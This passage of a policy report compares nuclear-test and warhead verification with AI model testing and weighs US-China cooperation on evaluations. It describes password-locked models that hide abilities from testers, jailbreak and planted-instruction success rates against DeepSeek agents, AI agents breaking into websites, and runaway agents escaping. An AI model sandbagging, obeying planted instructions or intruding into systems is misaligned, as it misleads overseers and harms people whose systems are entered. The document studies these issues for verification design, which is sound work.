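These experiences led researchers at King's College London to separate confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's motives. They ran simulations with British and Norwegian partners for participants from six countries, including Russia and the United States. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) expect complete confidence to be very difficult or impossible because some information will always stay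 secret, so inspectors have to rely on trust for the rest. The British and Norwegian governments warn that inspectors may then mistake their liking for the hosts for confidence in the process. Brunts (2020), reviewing the researchers' later book, writes that the gap between what inspectors can see and what they must accept may matter much more in real inspections than in simulations.

No real inspection of this kind has taken place, and according to VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, no treaty has ever provided for verifying warheads. Britain and Norway were already close allies before their joint work began, which probably explains much of their goodwill. Britain also had a diplomatic reason to take part, because it could present the work to other governments as progress on its duty to pursue disarmament. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *The Disarmament Laboratory*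 (2019) therefore studies British verification research as "performance" as well as "substance".

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had lost the war and had little choice about admitting the inspectors, but it obstructed them for years. In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

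A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's work for their own purposes. The American government admitted installing equipment in Iraq that intercepted the security services' coded radio messages. In March the Washington Post described a second operation, which collected information unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM did not know about it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An American official told the journalist Barton Gellman that the United States had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Gellman's sources said the CIA hid the operation from UNSCOM's Swedish and Australian chairmen but told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

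Duelfer's position shows how a connection that builds trust with one side can make the other suspicious. In a United Nations interview, he recalled offering the Swedish chairman an easy link to parts of the US government. The commission needed such links, but once the eavesdropping became public, an American deputy with good contacts in Washington looked like evidence for what Iraq had been saying all along.

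The best competing explanation for UNSCOM's collapse is that Iraq would not disarm and the Security Council could not agree on a response. Scoblic (1999) gives these two reasons in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, and the timing supports them because the inspectors had left before the spying stories broke. Scott Ritter, a former chief inspector, blamed both CIA infiltration and weak support from Washington and the Security Council, according to Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*.

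The spying probably did more to stop UNSCOM from coming back. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, Crossette (1999) wrote that UN officials and diplomats worried the spying reports would harm other disarmament work too. According to the Washington Institute, the Security Council did not create a replacement until December 1999, and France, Russia and China abstained. The Council was also arguing about sanctions on Iraq, so distrust of the inspectors was only one possible reason for the delay.

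### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that seem to have mattered.

| Case | Agreed quantity to measure | Reciprocity | Protected secrets | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Arrival times and strength of seismic waves | Countries pooled their data | Few secrets at risk | Too weak for a treaty until the 1990s |
| Stations of 1986 | Seismic waves | Planned, but Washington obstructed visits | Moscow hesitated over recordings of its tests | Strong in Moscow, weak in Washington |
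| Joint Verification Experiment | Yield in kilotons | One explosion each | The governments shared test data in confidence | Strong enough on both sides |
| UK–Norway exercises | Presence of a declared material | The countries swapped roles | A red or green light | Enough for research |
| UNSCOM | Absence of banned weapons, which no single reading can prove | None | American agencies spied on Iraq | Divided Security Council |

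Five cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary, and friendly governments may find it easier to meet all four. Still, AI evaluation differs from the successful nuclear experiments on each condition.

American and Soviet scientists agreed on what a kiloton was, even though they argued about how to measure one. By contrast, an AI model's score means little without knowing how testers elicited the model's abilities, and poor elicitation tends to lower the score. Averaging several weak tests would therefore leave the error in place, just as taking more readings from Kazakhstan could not correct yield estimates that assumed the wrong type of rock.

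In the nuclear case, the remedy was to measure something whose size was already known. AI testers could try something similar by having a developer train a model to have a particular dangerous skill, then seeing how much of that skill the institutes can bring out. This would show how well the institutes' methods worked on that model, but it would be weaker evidence of how well they would work on a new model with abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

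*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from nuclear institutions by starting from something countable, the computing power companies use to train their largest models. But computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed.

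Nuclear tests are also easier to monitor from a distance than changes to an AI model. Each new explosion sends out a signal that distant instruments can record, but after a model has been tested, its developer can copy it, retrain it or remove its safeguards without any signal reaching the outside world. Monitoring a model is more like verifying warhead dismantlement, where inspectors have to keep track of one object from start to finish. But a sealed warhead container holds the only copy of what is inside, while a tester could confirm that one file of model weights had not changed and still know nothing about the other copies. AI also has its own initialization problem, since the tester usually has to take the developer's word that the model under test is the one it will release.

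In 1988 each side opened its own test site to the other, which gave it a reason to treat the other's fairly. Governments have usually preferred to check each other directly. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 checking mechanisms in bilateral arms agreements. In agreements with more than two parties, they ran only 53%, and international bodies ran much of the rest. *Who Watches?* recommends that AI oversight begin with governments checking laboratories directly while countries build up an international inspectorate.

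A government and a company cannot swap roles the way Britain and Norway did, because the company opens its systems while the government usually offers expertise and reveals little about its own use of AI. Most Network members could not swap roles with each other either, because few have a leading developer whose unreleased models they could offer. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to this kind of exchange when they tested each other's models in 2025.

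The red and green lights worked because both countries had designed the box and agreed on what it should detect. An AI institute could also report only that a model had passed, which would keep weapons information and company secrets out of the report. But a pass wouldn't show how hard the testers had tried to find problems. If several institutes wrote the test together, each would at least know what a pass required.

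Iraq shows the opposite danger, that inspectors or their governments will learn more than they are supposed to. Since CAISI's agreements with developers are partly meant to track international competition in AI, a foreign company or an ally might reasonably ask where else the results will go. Written limits on the use of test data would partly address that concern, but they would not have protected UNSCOM, because its own chairmen did not know about the second operation.

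Governments left good measurements unused for years while they disagreed about what they wanted. A book reviewer for NDU Press (2018) wrote that without political will and trust, verification may be limited "to a point of uselessness". Similarly, in autumn 2026, UK AISI's competence did not stop Washington from asking companies to hold their models back.

Governments working on AI safety have less time to wait for political relations to improve than those negotiating nuclear arms control did. Seismologists could spend twenty years refining their methods because the physics of an explosion stayed the same. An AI institute that pauses its work for two years will return to different models and may have to redevelop many of its tests.

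## Whether testing can build trust between the United States and China

The United States and China make the world's most capable AI models, and each has strong reasons to doubt what the other says about its models. In autumn 2026 their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the Americans said they expected to compare testing methods. There is no public sign that the two countries have tested a model together. Joint testing would expose secrets that each wants to keep from the other, and the technology for proving that a test was done honestly is still mostly at the research stage.

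### What the two governments have agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China gave no time frame and the United States had issued no similar statement. By late September the two governments' accounts matched. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence".

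The first meeting had taken place a few days earlier as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the September meeting. Their involvement gives the dialogue senior backing, but it also ties AI safety to trade. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the September talks. Keeping them out may be harder if the trade truce lapses on 10 January 2027.

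Testing became part of the plans in November, when Bessent said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But VOA, citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the incident channel was not yet operating and that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

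Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump then told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI safety rules and would work on them together, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Neither government appears to have published any result by early December.

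### What the incident channel could do

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

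These examples are realistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and got into an Australian government website. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems in the same way. It is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Warning another country about an AI incident may build more trust than exchanging testing methods, because the country can check whether the warning is true. If the United States warned China that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network, Chinese defenders could look for the agent at the location given in the warning. The United States would also have given up the chance that the intrusion would go unnoticed. A government that had attacked on purpose might send a similar warning once it was caught,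 so a warning is most convincing when it arrives early and includes details that an attacker would want to hide.

### From comparing methods to inspecting models

Two governments could cooperate on testing in several ways, and some would require them to reveal much more than others.

| Form of cooperation | What it involves | What each side reveals | Position between the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
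| Exchanging methods | Officials explain how they design, run and score tests | Some of its testing practice | Planned for November 2026, with no published result |
| Parallel testing | Each country runs an agreed test on its own models and reports the scores | The test and its scores | No known case |
| Joint testing | Staff from both countries plan, run and analyse a test of the same model | Its tools, its skill at elicitation and possibly flaws in its models | No known case |
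| Inspection | One country examines the other's unreleased models or the computers that run them | Some of its most valuable secrets | No known case |

Bessent's plan covers only exchanging methods. This would still be useful, because the Network's exercises showed how easily two competent institutes can get different scores for the same model. China and the United States would need to resolve such differences before they could compare results.

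Exchanging testing methods is a weak signal of good intentions because so little is at stake. A government that meant to hide its most dangerous model could still send officials to a meeting about scoring tests, and might learn something useful there. Parallel testing would put more at risk, provided each country agreed in advance to report its scores whatever they were.

Trump has said he doesn't want to go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

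### The dangers of testing with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine how joint research on AI safety could backfire. They consider four risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities in general, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal sensitive information.
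- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

A joint test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would carry all of these risks. The test would need questions about the steps at which most attempts fail, and an answer key that explains how to overcome them, so sharing both would give a rival the hardest problems and their solutions. Even the questions alone could show which obstacles a government's experts consider most important. Nuclear questions would be even riskier to share, because American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it.

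Elicitation techniques are also hard to share safely, because a military laboratory could use them. The country with the better testers, which would probably also have the better models, would give away more than it received.

The findings could be as sensitive as the test. If a joint team found a way around an American model's safeguards, Chinese officials would know before the developer had fixed the flaw. The same would be true for American officials and a Chinese model. The test software also has to run close to the model, and a hidden flaw in it could let one side copy the weights or change the scores.

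Hacking tests are also difficult because each country sees the other as a likely attacker. CSIS reports that after the May summit, Trump said he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and Xi had talked about American ones. But fear of attack also gives China a reason to take part. One contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says Beijing worries that American firms will develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. It argues that this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication.

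Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and research into verification may be suitable areas for cooperation. For biological weapons, a protocol could specify how many people take part in a study, what help they may use, who marks their work and how large an effect should cause alarm. Each country could then write its own secret questions. To check whether their methods were equally demanding, the two countries could first try them on a harmless skill, such as growing a common laboratory bacterium. If their results agreed, each would have some reason to think the other could run the secret test properly, though it would still have to trust the other to do so.

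### Proving that a test was honest

Suppose China reported that its newest model had passed an agreed test. American officials would want to know whether the testers had used the same model that Chinese companies and ministries run, asked the agreed questions, and recorded the answers correctly. They would also want to know whether China had a stronger model that nobody had tested.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file of a model's weights, could tie the result to a particular model. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the tested file and the file on the company's servers have the same hash, they are the same model. But somebody has to compute the hash on those servers, and American officials would have little reason to believe one that the company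 simply sent them.

Some chips can help with this because they have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The chip signs a statement of which program and files it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside such an area. Their design keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer, so neither has to trust the other with them. This design does much the same job as the box with red and green lights that Britain and Norway designed for warheads.

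The two sides would still have to trust the chip. Most of the leading designers of such chips are American, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. Chinese officials would probably be reluctant to accept an American chip's signature as proof, and American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. Owners can also attack the chip. In 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a government would have to any computer on its territory.

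*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes six largely independent approaches, to avoid depending on any single safeguard. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have to get past several of them at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

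Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. If monitoring devices recorded what went into and came out of the chips, inspectors could pick records at random, run the same inputs through the declared model on equipment that both sides trusted, and see whether the outputs matched. Suppose that a fraction f of the records came from a different model and that inspectors checked n of them. Their chance of finding at least one mismatch would be

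1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records came from an undeclared model, checking 300 would expose it about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% did, the same number of checks would expose it about 26% of the time. In practice, inspectors would have to allow for small differences, because the same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, and a cheat might hide minor changes within that margin. Random checks also cannot reveal a data centre that the other country has kept secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) takes this possibility seriously, assuming that the states involved hardly trust each other and would spend heavily to conceal violations.

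A test can mislead even when the hash matches and nobody has tampered with the chip. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would underestimate such a model, even with the right file. They found that a little further training on good answers often restored the hidden ability. To do the same with a Chinese model, however, American testers would need enough access to retrain it, which is much more than they would need to ask it questions.

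A chip's cryptographic signature cannot show how hard the testers tried, so American officials would still have to trust the Chinese testers whenever the result was reassuring.

### What American testers have found in Chinese models

CAISI has been able to test Chinese models without solving these problems, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so it knew exactly what it was testing.

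NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The security gap was wider. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

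These findings are useful to anyone considering a DeepSeek model, but they were unlikely to win Chinese trust. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. A Chinese reader could reasonably see the evaluation as marketing, whatever the quality of the security tests.

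CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek did little to show that CAISI was honest, because the findings served American interests. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe those findings if CAISI published an equally detailed report on weaknesses found in an American model but not in a Chinese competitor.

A Chinese institute would not have to take CAISI's word for the results, though. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and try to break the safeguards, so the institute could confirm the finding or show where it was wrong. Rivals need little trust in each other to accept a weakness that both have found, and there is already some agreement of this kind. Two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* paper that its own safety tests had also found its R1 model especially vulnerable to jailbreaking.

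Chinese testers are in a worse position to examine American models. Most of the strongest ones are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. The American government can study many of China's best models in its own laboratories, while Chinese researchers must find a way to reach a service that its owner controls. The United States therefore has little need to bargain for access, and China would find it hard to offer anything in exchange that it had not already published.

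A third country might help by acting as a referee. The UK worked with CAISI to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, but Beijing would probably not regard Britain as neutral. Singapore has led much of the Network's testing, but Beijing might doubt its neutrality too, because Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia also signed, so half of the Network's ten members had joined the American initiative. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

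### Who would test for China

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

The members of the China AI Safety and Development Association are existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main role was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, whereas the British and American institutes were set up mainly to do technical work.

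Some of its members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an analysis of severe risks from recent models. It used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable danger, and found that no model had crossed a red line. American and Chinese testers could compare methods at this level of detail without sharing secrets. However, the laboratory's researchers cannot speak for the Chinese state or order a company to hand over an unreleased model.

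The Chinese state has that power, but several agencies share it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an opinion article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, lists the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission among the bodies that oversee AI. Some agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work in research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models or internal records. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. They would still need testing teams and enough computing power to judge which models to limit.

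A joint test would therefore first require a difficult decision about which Chinese body should work with CAISI. The association has the expertise and the international contacts, but a ministry would have to obtain the model and might want its security services involved. If it did, American developers would be sharing information with those services too, however much they trusted the scientists.

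### Accusations of copying

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the first AI dialogue, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

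The alleged method was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This makes American developers wary of joint testing, because a tester also asks a model many questions and keeps the answers. A safety test usually needs far fewer answers than a serious attempt to copy a model, so limits on the number and subject of questions could reduce the risk of copying. But a test of a model's full ability would require its best answers to hard problems, which are the kind a competitor would want to train on.

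Testing could also have a limited use in investigating the accusation. If investigators could show that a Chinese model reproduced distinctive features of an American one, outsiders could examine the evidence. Similar answers alone would prove little, because the internet is full of text written by American models and any company may collect some of it by accident. Chinese experts could challenge the evidence only if the United States published it, but publishing it might teach other companies how to avoid detection.

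The talks went ahead twelve days after the accusation, which shows that both governments wanted dialogue enough to continue it during a serious dispute. But neither had yet given the other anything that would be painful to lose.

### Where to begin

Researchers who want more cooperation disagree about what should come first. Several at Brookings favour starting with a few dangers that threaten both countries, and some scholars at Tsinghua University take a similar view. The two institutions have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. In the same article, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that the two governments start by explaining how they see the risks and what each can do about them at home.

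The United States and China could start by testing only for dangers that threaten both, such as a runaway agent or a terrorist with a biological weapon. Neither country gains from these, so each has less reason to lie about them. But knowledge about these dangers often has military uses. An agent that escapes by accident uses the same skills as one that a government sends to attack, so testing those skills would help both countries prepare for either. Reporting incidents avoids some of this problem because a country can describe what an agent did without revealing how to build it.

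Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, have described an approach that needs no agreement. Each country could improve its own testing and safeguards in parallel, for its own reasons, and learn from what the other publishes. This avoids most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe, and a safer Chinese model is good for Americans whether or not anyone in Washington trusts the company that made it. It would do less to build trust, because a government can't tell from published rules and test results how the other country treats its secret models. Parallel work also wouldn't help in a race where each side would take more care only if it knew the other was doing so.

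Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society and Simon Hedlin argue in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* that the incident channel will be of little use until companies give their own governments the information it is supposed to carry. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets a deadline for doing so. A Trump administration task force is working on a reporting system, but the task force is not a regulator. Triolo likewise told VOA that both countries would first need domestic reporting rules and then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

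Better domestic incident reporting seems the most practical of the proposals. An American official who learns about an accident from the newspapers cannot warn Beijing in time, however good relations are. Better reporting would also be useful if the talks collapsed. A lack of capacity can be a real obstacle, but it can also be an excuse for delay, so the two governments could start with a small trial. They could agree on a form for reporting incidents, send each other an invented example, and check whether the right officials received and understood it.

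Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to protect what they know. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure that helps each government understand the risks. Chan supports the talks but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

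The evidence so far fits McGuire's view better than it fits hopes for joint testing. Competition need not prevent progress forever, since the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they measured each other's nuclear explosions. But it does affect whether trust or testing comes first. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". If Chen is right, Washington and Beijing will need some trust from another source before they can test models together, and the first useful evidence of it may be whether either government phones the other after an accident.
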